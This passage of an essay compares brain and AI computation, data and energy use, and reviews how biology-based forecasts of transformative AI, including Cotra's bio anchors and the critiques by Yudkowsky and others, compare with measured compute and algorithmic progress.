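With Carlsmith's central figure, though, the gap is large enough to remain after these corrections. So if the model's page is as good as the person's, current AI can already write such a page with less running compute than a brain uses.

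### Child-sized training data

Language models need far more words than people do to learn language. According to the BabyLM Challenge (2026), a yearly competition to train language models on about as much language as a child hears, DeepMind's Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion words. That is over 10,000 for every word a 13-year-old has heard. The largest models of 2026 may have been trained on far more. At the 120 tokens per active parameter that *My picture of the present in AI* assumes, a model with 1.2 trillion active parameters would be trained on about 10¹⁴ words, counting repeats, or as many as a million children together hear by age 13.

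BabyLM's main track lets models train on up to 100 million words, with at most ten passes over them. One of its tests, BLiMP, uses pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar, such as "the cats sleep" and "the cats sleeps", and checks whether the model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Random guessing scores 50%. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English score on the 2026 leaderboard was 80.75% as of 6 May.

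*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) followed the training of Pythia models, ordinary language models trained on about 230 billion words. The model with 160 million parameters reached 74.4% on BLiMP, and the one with 410 million reached 80.5%. The best BabyLM entry matched the larger model's score with about 2,300 times fewer words, though the versions of the test may have differed slightly. Most of Pythia's training text was therefore unnecessary for learning this kind of grammar.

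BabyLM models learn much less than children do from the same number of words. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) described the entry with the best score at the time on a test of everyday world knowledge, which was 59.54%, where guessing gets 50%. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reported that some entries came close to a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, but all fell short of people on a broader set of language tasks. The challenge's organisers had also hoped to give models new tasks through prompts alone, but found that 100 million words were too few for models to develop this ability reliably. They cite evidence that the necessary circuits form only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 19 times what a child hears by age 13.

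Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, found that even on grammar tests, models trained on child-sized amounts of data generally stay below human level. They also object that a model may read each sentence ten times, while a child hears it once. The training text is not always what a child would hear, either. The winner of the 2024 competition took about a third of its text from the BabyLM collection and the rest from educational web pages and synthetic text, so only about 10% was speech involving children. *Baby Scale* (2026) used more realistic text, transcribed from videos recorded by children aged 6 to 36 months. Models trained on it improved acceptably at grammar as the amount of text grew, but learned less about meaning and the world than models trained on synthetic text.

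Children are an existence proof that a learner with an evolved brain, who can also see, touch things and ask questions, can learn a language from about 100 million words. BabyLM has provided a much narrower existence proof, that a machine can learn a good deal of English grammar from 100 million words.

### Why models need less computation to run but more text to learn

The compute needed to run a model depends on how many parameters it uses for each token, not on how much text it was trained on. Developers can therefore get the same ability from a smaller model by training it on more text, which adds compute once, during training, but reduces the compute needed for every reply. They can also build a model with many parameters that uses only a fraction of them, the active parameters, for each token. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that the 1.2 trillion active parameters would belong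 to a model with at least 5 to 10 trillion in total.

A child, by contrast, has 10¹⁴ or more synapses but learns from very little text. By age 13, a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s has performed about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, or 4 × 10¹⁵ for each word heard. Training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, so the large model above uses about 10¹³ FLOP per word, some 400 times less than the child. Most of the child's computation goes to things other than language, but the brain can still use much more computation on each word than the model does.

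BabyLM models are trained with too little computation to show whether computation on the brain's scale could make up for having so little text. GPT-BERT, the winning design of 2024, has about 120 million parameters. The organisers later trained it on about 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats, which takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP, about as much as a brain performs in twenty minutes. There is some evidence that more computation helps. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reported a strong correlation between training FLOP and scores when entrants could train on their text as many times as they liked. A year later, after the organisers had limited the number of passes through the text, Charpentier and colleagues found no strong relationship in the main tracks.

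Children may also learn in a different way. *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) compared how vocabulary grows with the amount of language heard or read. Children learned more words from each additional stretch of experience than from the one before. Language models didn't speed up, even when trained on speech addressed to children. The paper offers this difference as a possible explanation for the gap, but doesn't explain why children speed up. The comparison is a little unfair to the largest models, because much of what they read is about law, chemistry or other languages, which no child learns.

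### Energy for three hours of work

When a reply would take a person more than a minute to write, a chatbot typically uses less energy to produce it than the person's brain alone would. Google put the median text prompt to its Gemini app at 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, and Microsoft researchers, in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours for large-scale services. A 20-watt brain uses 0.31 watt-hours in 56 seconds.

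The saving is smaller in energy than in operations. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, says that a reply takes roughly 10¹⁴ operations, which a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform in a tenth of a second. These figures imply that the data centre uses about 500 times as much energy per operation as the brain. Less than half of a data centre's power goes to its chips, and chips that generate text spend a lot of energy moving parameters out of memory.

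Longer tasks need an *agent*, a system that makes a plan, writes and runs code, reads the results and tries again. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of task a model can complete at a given success rate, where length is the time a human professional takes. *Reevaluating AI 2027 timelines takeoff alignment and China* lists this *time horizon* as 38 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5 in August 2025 and 186 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026.

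To estimate the energy use of AI agents, the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather logged eight weeks of his work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent (*The real energy use of agentic AI*, The Climate Brink, August 2026). His 1,138 prompts led to more than 14,000 calls to the model, and about 96% of the tokens it processed were earlier material that the agent was rereading. He estimates that a median session used 600 watt-hours, with a range of 250 to 1,200. He also cites Simon Couch's estimate of 41 watt-hours for a much shorter median session.

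Suppose such a session does a job that takes a person 186 minutes:

| What we count | Watt-hours |
|---|---|
| Person: brain only, 20 watts | 62 |
| Person: whole resting body, 100 watts | 310 |
| Person: body and a 50-watt laptop | 465 |
| Person: a share of all food eaten from birth to age 62 | 2,100 |
| Agent: Couch's median session | 41 |
| Agent: Hausfather's median session | 600 |

The lifetime food figure assumes that the person consumes an average of 100 watts of food energy, starts work at 22 and works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years. That comes to 680 watt-hours of food for each hour worked. By Hausfather's figure, the agent uses ten times as much energy as the brain, twice as much as the body, and less than a third as much as a worker when childhood, sleep and weekends are included.

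Including the energy used to supply food makes the comparison more favourable to the agent. By common estimates, producing, transporting and cooking food in the United States takes roughly ten times the energy in the food itself, which would bring the worker's total to about 20,000 watt-hours. The agent's total would also rise if it included building the data centre, making its chips, failed attempts and the time a person spends checking the work.

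The comparison's weakest part is its assumption that the session and the job match. METR didn't measure energy, and Hausfather didn't measure how long his sessions would have taken a person. His figures also come from one heavy user. We can avoid the assumption by calculating how much human work a session must replace to break even on energy. A 600 watt-hour session must replace 30 hours of work if we count only the brain, six hours if we count the body, and 53 minutes if we count lifetime food.

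### Education and training

The worker's lifetime food roughly accounts for their education, so the agent's energy use should include a share of its training. Ostrovsky estimates that a free chatbot uses 0.6 watt-hours to reply to a 100-word prompt, including a share of the energy used to develop the model. This is about twice the figure from Microsoft's researchers, which covers only running the model. If development also doubles the energy of an agent's session, Hausfather's median rises to 1,200 watt-hours, still less than the worker's 2,100.

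The total energy for one training run looks very different. Ostrovsky says that training Grok 4 took as much energy as a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. If this means all the energy they use, including petrol and heating, it comes to about 320 gigawatt-hours, enough for 57,000 brains to grow up. The same amount would cover all the energy that 125 Americans use in 32 years, so the two comparisons differ by a factor of more than 400.

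*Conversational Agents and the Understanding of Human Language* (2026) says that a brain's daily energy use is a million times smaller than the gigawatt-hours needed to train a language model, even after allowing for the difference in training time. A gigawatt-hour is more than a million times what a brain uses in a day, but only about 180 times what it uses in 32 years.

A trained model can also serve many people at once, whereas each new programmer has to be raised and educated separately. ChatGPT had about a billion weekly users in June 2026. If a model with that many users took 320 gigawatt-hours to train, each user's share would be 320 watt-hours, or what a brain uses in 16 hours. If experiments and unreleased models bring the total to ten times as much, in line with Denain and Wu's estimate of OpenAI's spending, each share is still less than a brain uses in a week.

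### From sunlight to useful work

Food and electricity can both come from sunlight, so some people argue that a fair comparison should start there. One version of the calculation assumes that 0.35% of the sunlight falling on farmland becomes energy in food. A person who uses 100 watts then needs about 29 kilowatts of sunlight. Solar panels and power lines deliver about 13% of sunlight as electricity. If ten gaming graphics cards at 200 watts each can do a person's work, they need:

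2,000 watts ÷ 0.13 ≈ 15,000 watts of sunlight

By this calculation the machine needs about half as much sunlight as the person.

The result depends on the assumption that ten graphics cards are enough, which nobody has shown. The machine needs less sunlight than the person only if it uses no more than 3.7 kilowatts of electricity. The 20-kilowatt machine that Byrnes considered would need about 150 kilowatts of sunlight, five times as much as the person. Even the original ten cards would need more sunlight than the person if they ran in a typical AI data centre, because less than half the power there reaches the chips.

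Other corrections favor the machine, because it can work day and night, while a person works perhaps 2,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year but has to eat throughout. If we count sunlight per hour of work, the limit rises from 3.7 to about 16 kilowatts. Including meat in the person's diet would raise the limit further, since animals turn only a small part of their feed into food, but storing solar power for the night would lower it.

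The calculation is useful for deciding whether to use land for crops or solar panels, if someone first measures what the machine needs. It can't show how efficiently a brain or a chip computes, because the machine's advantage comes from solar panels capturing sunlight about 40 times as efficiently as crops do.

### Features of the brain that save energy

In *Looking to the brain to improve energy efficiency of AI* (*Current Biology*, 2026), Toyoizumi, Lau and colleagues look for the brain's energy savings in its architecture, signalling and learning. They compare each with current AI systems, from cells up to thought. They want engineers to borrow the principles that save energy, not to copy biology for its own sake.

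They also point out that the brain uses energy at a nearly constant rate whatever it is doing, which complicates the comparison of energy per task. The brain in the table would have used almost the same 62 watt-hours if the person had rested for those three hours. Giving the task to an agent therefore saves hardly any of the person's energy and adds 600 watt-hours in a data centre, unless it means that fewer people are needed.

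Toyoizumi and colleagues suggest that the brain may use its quiet periods for background work that makes active thinking less demanding. This may also bear on the debate over how many times BabyLM models should be trained on the same text. The organisers of the early competitions set no limit, arguing that people can keep learning from memories of what they have heard. Bazin and colleagues reply that the organisers did not justify this. If the brain does relearn from old conversations while it rests, a child may learn several times from a sentence heard only once.

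## Can either argument predict when AI will have enough computation?

Forecasters predict when AI will arrive by comparing the brain's computation with how much computation engineers can buy each year. Yudkowsky objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* that you might as well predict AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, the power the brain uses.

### Would watts have done as badly?

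Past computers provide a rough test. ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers, drew about 150 kilowatts in 1945, enough to power 7,500 brains, so a forecaster who compared power use would have expected AI by then. A forecaster who used Moravec's first estimate of the brain's speed, 10¹³ operations per second, would have expected AI in the 2000s, when supercomputers passed that speed. No machine can yet do everything a brain does, so both dates are too early, but the first is off by at least 80 years and the second by about 20 so far.

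Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, answered the analogy by listing what would have to be true before he took a forecast based on power use seriously. AI would have to improve steadily as it used more power. Machines would have to start succeeding at tasks like vision just as their power use came within a few orders of magnitude of the brain's, and to act like insects when they used roughly as much power as an insect. There would also have to be no better measure than power, and he thinks computation is a better one.

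Karnofsky is right about that, but the analogy still has some force. Computing per watt keeps changing, and so does ability per FLOP. By Christiano's estimate, computing per watt improved about a thousandfold between 2000 and 2018, or roughly 1.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's figures imply that the training compute needed for a fixed result has recently been falling threefold a year. By these numbers, ability per FLOP is now changing faster than computing per watt. A forecaster can account for such changes if their rate is steady and someone has measured it, so the forecast depends heavily on how well people can measure algorithmic progress.

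### A soft upper bound

Karnofsky mainly objected that Yudkowsky had attacked an assumption Cotra didn't make. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, the character representing Open Philanthropy assumes that people will build AI with the methods of 2020. Cotra had estimated when one particular route, training a very large model with those methods and their gradual improvements, would become affordable. If someone finds a cheaper route first, AI will arrive earlier than she estimated. Karnofsky therefore reads her dates as a soft upper bound on when AI will arrive.

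This is sound as long as the compute-heavy method works, because the compute needed today can't exceed what a method people already know would need. Yudkowsky thought it probably wouldn't work. He suspected that the exact GPT design, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. Karnofsky thought something close to GPT was a strong contender, given enough compute and a few more decades of ideas.

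An upper bound is also less useful than a forecast. If AI arrives in 2030, an upper bound of 2050 will have been correct but of little help to someone deciding in 2020 how urgently to prepare. Cotra read her results as a rough central estimate, not only as an upper bound. She expected her model to overstate the chance of AI in the very near term, when data or testing might delay it, and to understate the chance of AI by about 2075, since people would probably have found another route by then. Karnofsky's median was about 2060.

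Yudkowsky also found it suspicious that Cotra's median was 2050, exactly thirty years after her forecast. He cited Platt's law, a half-serious rule that every forecast puts AI thirty years in the future. Karnofsky replied that past forecasts don't follow the rule very closely. He added that if AI arrives between 2025 and 2040, as Yudkowsky seemed to expect, "a few decades" was a good answer for the last few decades. This second point is hard to rebut, because a forecast of thirty years made in 1998 might turn out to be nearly right.

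### The input that changed most

In a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Shulman gave a different reason to watch compute. The compute used for AI has grown by many orders of magnitude, while the human labour applied to AI has grown by only a few. More compute also lets researchers run more experiments, which helps them write better software, so some software progress comes from hardware progress. He would include labour and time in a forecast but put the most effort into modelling compute.

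Kosoy objected that algorithms keep improving even when the number of researchers is steady, so a forecaster still has to predict when algorithms and compute together will reach the human level. Shulman accepted that graphs alone can't separate the effects of two causes that rise together. But people have also run old software on new hardware and new software on old hardware, and he thought such studies tended to attribute more of the progress to hardware. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, pointed out that a fixed chess program needs enormous increases in compute for modest gains in strength, so the input that grew fastest didn't necessarily contribute the most.

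Shulman's argument is a good reason to graph compute first. It doesn't say how far up the graph human-level AI lies.

### What Moravec predicted

Yudkowsky treats Moravec as a warning to later forecasters, arguing that Moravec was wrong to think one supercomputer as powerful as a brain would be enough for AI. Several commenters checked Moravec's writing and thought this criticism was unfair.

In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec calculated that on the existing trend, a $10 million supercomputer would reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer would do so by 2030. Christiano took the surrounding text to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between 2010 and 2030, with a wide margin of error. Kokotajlo skimmed the book and found a prediction that machines would surpass people in every important way within fifty years, or by 2038. He also passed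 on another reader's claim that the book predicts human-level machines by 2028.

Gwern described a still more cautious forecast, in which human-level compute would cost $1,000 sometime in the 2020s. Moravec had drawn several trend lines, and only the steepest reached that price by 2020 or 2021. Yudkowsky replied that Moravec might have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998. That is possible, but the passage that gives a range of 2010 to 2030 comes from the 1988 book.

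Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. The RTX 4090, the graphics card that Byrnes thought might run a mind, came out in 2022 at about $1,600 and performs eight times the 10¹³ operations per second that Moravec predicted for 2030. His forecast for AI can't be judged yet, because most of the dates that readers have found in his work are still in the future.

### Turning an efficiency claim into a rate

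To get a date from an efficiency argument, a forecaster has to know how quickly people will close the gap between the present requirement and the minimum. Suppose the present requirement is R times the compute that builders can afford. If the compute they can afford grows h-fold a year and the requirement shrinks g-fold a year, then:

years until AI = log R ÷ log (g × h)

The efficiency argument implies only that g can stay above 1 for a long time. You can measure g only on a task that machines can already do, and its value depends on which task you choose.

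Christiano's chess comparison shows how much the estimated saving from two decades of better programming depends on the standard of play. Better programs cut the compute needed to win the 1995 championship 50-fold by the time Stockfish 8 came out in 2016, which is only about 1.2-fold a year over 21 years. Hardware improved far more over the same period, enough to cut the cost of winning in 1995 by well over a thousandfold. But for the 2015 standard of play, which the old algorithms basically can't reach, the saving from better programs is practically infinite.

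Software and hardware also depend on each other, which further complicates forecasts. Shulman noted that new algorithms tend to work badly on old machines. Steiner replied that modern versions of Stockfish beat old programs on equal hardware, except on old computers without enough memory to load the modern versions.

No machine has reached the level that matters for AI. Kosoy asked what it could mean for transformative AI to need some number of "2020 FLOP" if the algorithms of 2020 stop improving before they get that far. Kokotajlo answered that 10³⁵ FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods, and said that Cotra gave this about a 50% chance. Xu hoped that each generation of algorithms would beat the last by a predictable ratio, but admitted that the starting estimate could be as wrong as a 1950 estimate of how many watts AI would need.

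### How the forecasts turned out

By 2026 there was enough data to check g and h, but not R. Alexander's review, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, relies on a report card that John Crox published in 2025 using Epoch AI's measurements. Crox graded a 2023 forecast by Tom Davidson, who had extended Cotra's model to include AI that speeds up AI research. That extension moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

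| Growth per year | Cotra and Davidson | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the largest training runs | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute (the two multiplied) | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

(The 2.8 follows from the other two forecast figures.) Cotra and Davidson were close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but they left out the growing length of training runs. At the forecast rates, it takes about 22 years to cover the twelve orders of magnitude between GPT-3 and 10³⁵ FLOP. Correcting only the growth in compute shortens that to 18 years, and correcting only algorithmic progress shortens it to 13.

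Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any of the model's other three main parts. Her main source was a 2020 study by Hernandez and Brown of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. By 2019, researchers could match AlexNet with 44 times less training compute, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI because image classification was a narrow problem with a clear score that many people were trying to improve, while nobody could work directly on reducing the compute needed to train a system that didn't exist yet. Transformative AI might also need separate improvements in several areas, such as vision, language and motor control.

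These arguments were reasonable, but they led to an adjustment in the wrong direction. Alexander explains that matching AlexNet was an easy target, for which researchers had already found most of the savings, and that measured progress can be ten times faster on hard tasks than on easy ones. The chess result follows the same pattern. Even with the unadjusted 1.7, Cotra's model would have projected about 18 years for the twelve orders of magnitude, so most of the error came from choosing that kind of measurement.

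With Epoch's numbers, Crox gets a date of 2030 from Davidson's model. A simplified version of the calculation shows how little the biology now matters. Start with 10²³ FLOP in 2020, let effective compute grow at a constant rate, and see when it reaches the median for each of Cotra's anchors:

| Anchor | Median FLOP | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 2029 | 2025 |
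| Neural network, short horizon | 10³¹ | 2034 | 2028 |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 2039 | 2030 |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 2041 | 2031 |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10³⁸ | 2047 | 2035 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 2052 | 2037 |

Cotra's own dates were later than the middle column because she expected growth to slow. Going from the lowest anchor to the highest delays the forecast date by 23 years at the growth rate she assumed, but by only about 12 at the measured rate. An error of three orders of magnitude in the biological estimate shifts the date by about three years.

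The lifetime anchor's prediction has already failed. Cotra used it to estimate that training transformative AI would take about 10²⁸ FLOP, used as efficiently as in 2020. No training run has reached 10²⁸ actual FLOP, but efficiency has tripled each year since then. Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, equivalent to about 10²⁹ FLOP at 2020 efficiency, and Grok 4 didn't transform the world.

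Alexander also argues that we can rule out the short-horizon anchor, because AI systems can now do most tasks that take people seconds and still aren't transformative. That doesn't follow, because Cotra's horizon is about feedback during training, not the length of the tasks a finished system can do, which is what METR measures. A model trained on quick feedback might still manage long tasks.

### Who was right about what

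The record supports Cotra on the method's riskiest assumption, that AI would keep improving smoothly as effective compute grew. Yudkowsky had expected some new approach to make the calculation irrelevant, and *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that this had not happened as of 2026. But Yudkowsky also argued that AI would come before the 2050s, because either deep learning would succeed sooner than Cotra thought or people would get impatient and find something else. Alexander credits him with this reasoning, since the first possibility seems to be happening.

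Two other critics' objections have held up well. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist had complained that an elaborate model's results could depend on one or two guessed numbers, and briefly mentioned algorithmic progress as an example. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that algorithms would improve faster than Cotra assumed. He also criticised her for using single values instead of ranges for quantities like this. Her model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecast, and ranges would have made early dates look more likely.

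No one has yet been proven right about how much computation AI will need. The date of 2030 matches what many forecasters now expect, but 2030 hasn't arrived, and those forecasters could also be wrong. In 2021, Yudkowsky thought people knew almost nothing about how the need for compute falls over time. People can now graph part of that decline, but only for abilities that machines already have. When Cotra needed to estimate the decline in 2020, the best available evidence gave the wrong answer.

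### Measuring algorithmic progress again

Newer measurements still disagree. *Algorithmic progress in language models* cites an earlier finding that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months, a 2.5-fold improvement each year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* uses NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as fast as possible, and finds an improvement of only about 1.6-fold a year when the data and model size stay the same.

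Holding the data fixed leaves out much of the gain in training efficiency. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained models on different combinations of published training recipes and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better text had made training 12 times more efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. Recipes alone improved efficiency by about 1.2-fold a year, close to the rate Cotra had assumed for all improvements together.

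| What people measured | Fall in compute per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the 1995 chess championship | 1.2-fold | Christiano |
| NanoGPT, with data and size fixed | 1.6-fold | *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* |
| Matching AlexNet | 1.7-fold | Hernandez and Brown |
| Small language models, recipes and data | 1.9-fold | Patel and Han |
| The largest language models | 3.0-fold | Epoch AI |

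Scale may explain much of the gap between the last two rows. Some improvements barely help small models but greatly help large ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which one technique reduces compute by about 10% at 10²⁰ FLOP but makes training four times more efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would show almost none of that gain.

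If Davidson's picture is right, g and h in the formula aren't independent, because some algorithmic progress is available only to people whose compute is also growing. He thinks this distorts AI companies' measurements very little, since they probably compare methods every few months at nearly the same scale. It matters more for a forecast that runs for decades. Josh You of Epoch AI finds in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Compute for the largest training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. If its growth slowed to 2.5-fold a year and algorithms kept improving threefold a year, the twelve orders of magnitude would take about 14 years instead of 12, and longer if algorithmic progress also slowed.

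Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, calculates that the price of a given score on five benchmarks has fallen 13-fold a year since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, compare this to the price of a new car falling from $50,000 to $296 in two years. This is the most dramatic figure, but it can't replace g in a forecast of training compute because it measures the price of running a finished model, which also reflects cheaper chips and the seller's profit.

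### The jump in 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI published data that might mean progress has sped up again. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 have done at *pretraining*, the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. It gives each model's *log-perplexity*, also called loss, on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, so a lower value means better predictions (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*).

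Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, which they wrote for METR, where Cotra now works. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2% a year before the change and at a rate of about 17% a year after it.

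This doesn't mean that algorithmic progress became seven times faster, because OpenAI's chart shows dates rather than training FLOP, which Raschka says he would still like to see. Without those figures, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the improvement came from better methods and how much from bigger training runs. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) offers the mundane explanation that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the model that ended this period as two years of research arriving at once. If so, the average over the whole period is a better guide than either line. By METR's two rates, the loss fell by roughly 0.19 in four years, or about 0.05 a year, which is twice the slow rate and a third of the fast one.

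The same data bear on Yudkowsky's suspicion that the GPT design would stall at about the level of GPT-4. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. For a while this seemed to support the suspicion, since OpenAI's gains came mostly from later stages of training. But GPT-4.5, which was simply larger, did about as well as the much later GPT-5.5, and the models after GPT-5.2 improved a great deal. It therefore seems more likely that pretraining stalled because OpenAI had stopped scaling than because the design had reached its limit. Mowshowitz also reports that the researcher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

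Loss is a poor guide to when AI will reach a particular ability. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, responded to OpenAI's graph by saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Forecasters also had trouble predicting which abilities would appear at which amount of FLOP.

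People also disagree about whether AI is now speeding up its own development. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guessed that AI's help accounted for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. In an entry from that month in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may instead have been getting a one-time boost from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, as OpenAI had a year earlier. OpenAI's models doubled their pace on Epoch's index of capabilities in 2024, when the company introduced this training, and coding agents were then too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's models doubled their pace only in late 2025.

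The forecasters who took METR's estimate at face value moved their dates much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect AI that can replace a company's whole research staff to arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow down. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also shortened his timelines, though he thinks a shortage of compute for experiments could still hold progress back later on. They all changed their minds because of evidence about how quickly AI research is moving, not because of a new estimate of the brain's computation. If nostalgebraist is right, the pace should settle down once the boost from reinforcement learning is used up, but if METR is right, g will keep rising as AI takes over more of the research, and any forecast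 that holds g constant will again give dates that are too late.

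## Which conclusions need only the existence proof, and which need the efficiency claim?

People use both arguments to draw conclusions about what human-level AI would lead to, though neither argument gives a date for its arrival. Some of these conclusions hold even if machines never become more efficient than the brain, while others hold only if machines can be far more efficient.

### A million watts each

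In his 80,000 Hours interview, Shulman works out how much machine labour the Earth could power. About 2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Collecting 5% of it would give each of eight billion people 1.25 million watts, which he rounds to a million:

1,000,000 watts ÷ 20 watts per brain = 50,000 brain equivalents per person

The same million watts would run 10,000 robots that each use 100 watts, as a human body does. Shulman mentions the brains and the robots together, but either group alone would use all of it.

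At $100 an hour, a machine that works all 8,760 hours in a year does $876,000 worth of work, so 50,000 of them do about $44 billion worth. Shulman rounds this up to more than $50 billion. He expects the price of such work to collapse once it becomes so plentiful, so nobody would earn that much.

The brain proves that a mind can run on 20 watts, and Shulman assumes that engineers will eventually build machines that are as efficient. His argument doesn't require the machines to be more efficient than the brain. The table shows what happens if they are, or if they fall far short. Its last column uses humanity's current power consumption, which he puts at about 10¹³ watts, or 1,250 watts per person.

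| Machine's energy efficiency | Watts per brain equivalent | Number per person, with a million watts each | Number per person, with today's energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times worse than a brain | 20,000 | 50 | 0.06 |
| Equal to a brain | 20 | 50,000 | 62 |
| 1,000 times better than a brain | 0.02 | 50 million | 62,500 |

Shulman's broad conclusion holds even if machines stay 1,000 times less energy-efficient than the brain, because the energy budget would still support fifty tireless workers for every person, enough to transform the economy. Machines would have to be 50,000 times less efficient than the brain before the budget supported only one per person. Efficiency matters much more in the early years, before anyone has built all the solar panels. If machines were 1,000 times less efficient than the brain, all of today's energy would run only one for every 16 people.

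The sunlight half of the calculation requires machines to outperform biology. By Shulman's figures, plants and other organisms capture only about 10¹⁴ watts, enough for 625 brain equivalents per person. It is safe to assume machines can do better, because solar panels already convert sunlight far more efficiently than plants do. Covering enough area is harder. Only about half the sunlight reaches the surface, so 20%-efficient panels would have to cover about 40% of the Earth, more than all its land. Shulman considers panels that are twice as efficient, floating platforms at sea, and moving computers into space.

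### How much improvement would be left?

Cannell's argument about the speed of AI progress depends on how far the brain is from the best possible machine, which an existence proof doesn't establish. In *Brain Efficiency*, he reasons that if the brain is six orders of magnitude from the practical limit on energy efficiency, hardware could improve by about six more orders after it matches the brain. He thought this would take perhaps two decades at current rates, which implies a doubling every year. If AI did the research, it could happen much faster, which forecasters call a *hard takeoff*. But if the brain is already near the limit, as he believes, matching it would use up most of the possible improvement and later progress would be slower.

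This measures the room for improvement from the brain, but AI would start improving from whatever hardware it first ran on. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* made a similar point, that the process starts when algorithms become as capable as the brain, not when hardware becomes as efficient. Cannell estimates that graphics processors are within a factor of 10 to 100 of their own practical limit. If the first human-level AI runs on them, its hardware could still improve that much even if the brain is perfectly efficient. At one doubling a year, that would take three to seven years.

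In a follow-up from April 2023, *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell separates the possible sources of improvement:

intelligence = intelligence per FLOP × FLOP per joule × joules

Cannell writes a second version of the formula with dollars in place of joules, and whichever resource is scarcer sets the limit. The dispute over the brain's energy efficiency concerns only the middle term, FLOP per joule. AI could also become more intelligent through better software or by using more energy. Cannell accepts that most of the uncertainty about a rapid takeoff lies in software.

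His best argument against a takeoff within days depends on the supply of chips, not on the brain's energy efficiency. New chips take months or years to arrive, and he estimated that all the high-end graphics processors in the world in 2023 could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP a day. If human-level AI took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the next level took ten times as much, training the next level would occupy all those processors for ten days, however inefficient brains are. The supply of chips has grown a great deal since 2023, but there is still a delay in making more.

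### Energy, speed and copies

A commenter on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* replied that a superintelligence could just build a brain the size of a factory. The basic point is sound, because a one-gigawatt power plant could run 50 million machines as efficient as a brain, or 50,000 machines that were 1,000 times less efficient. The commenter also thought that the output of a single plant left room for 10 to 30 orders of magnitude of improvement, which is far too many, since a factor of 50 million is less than eight orders.

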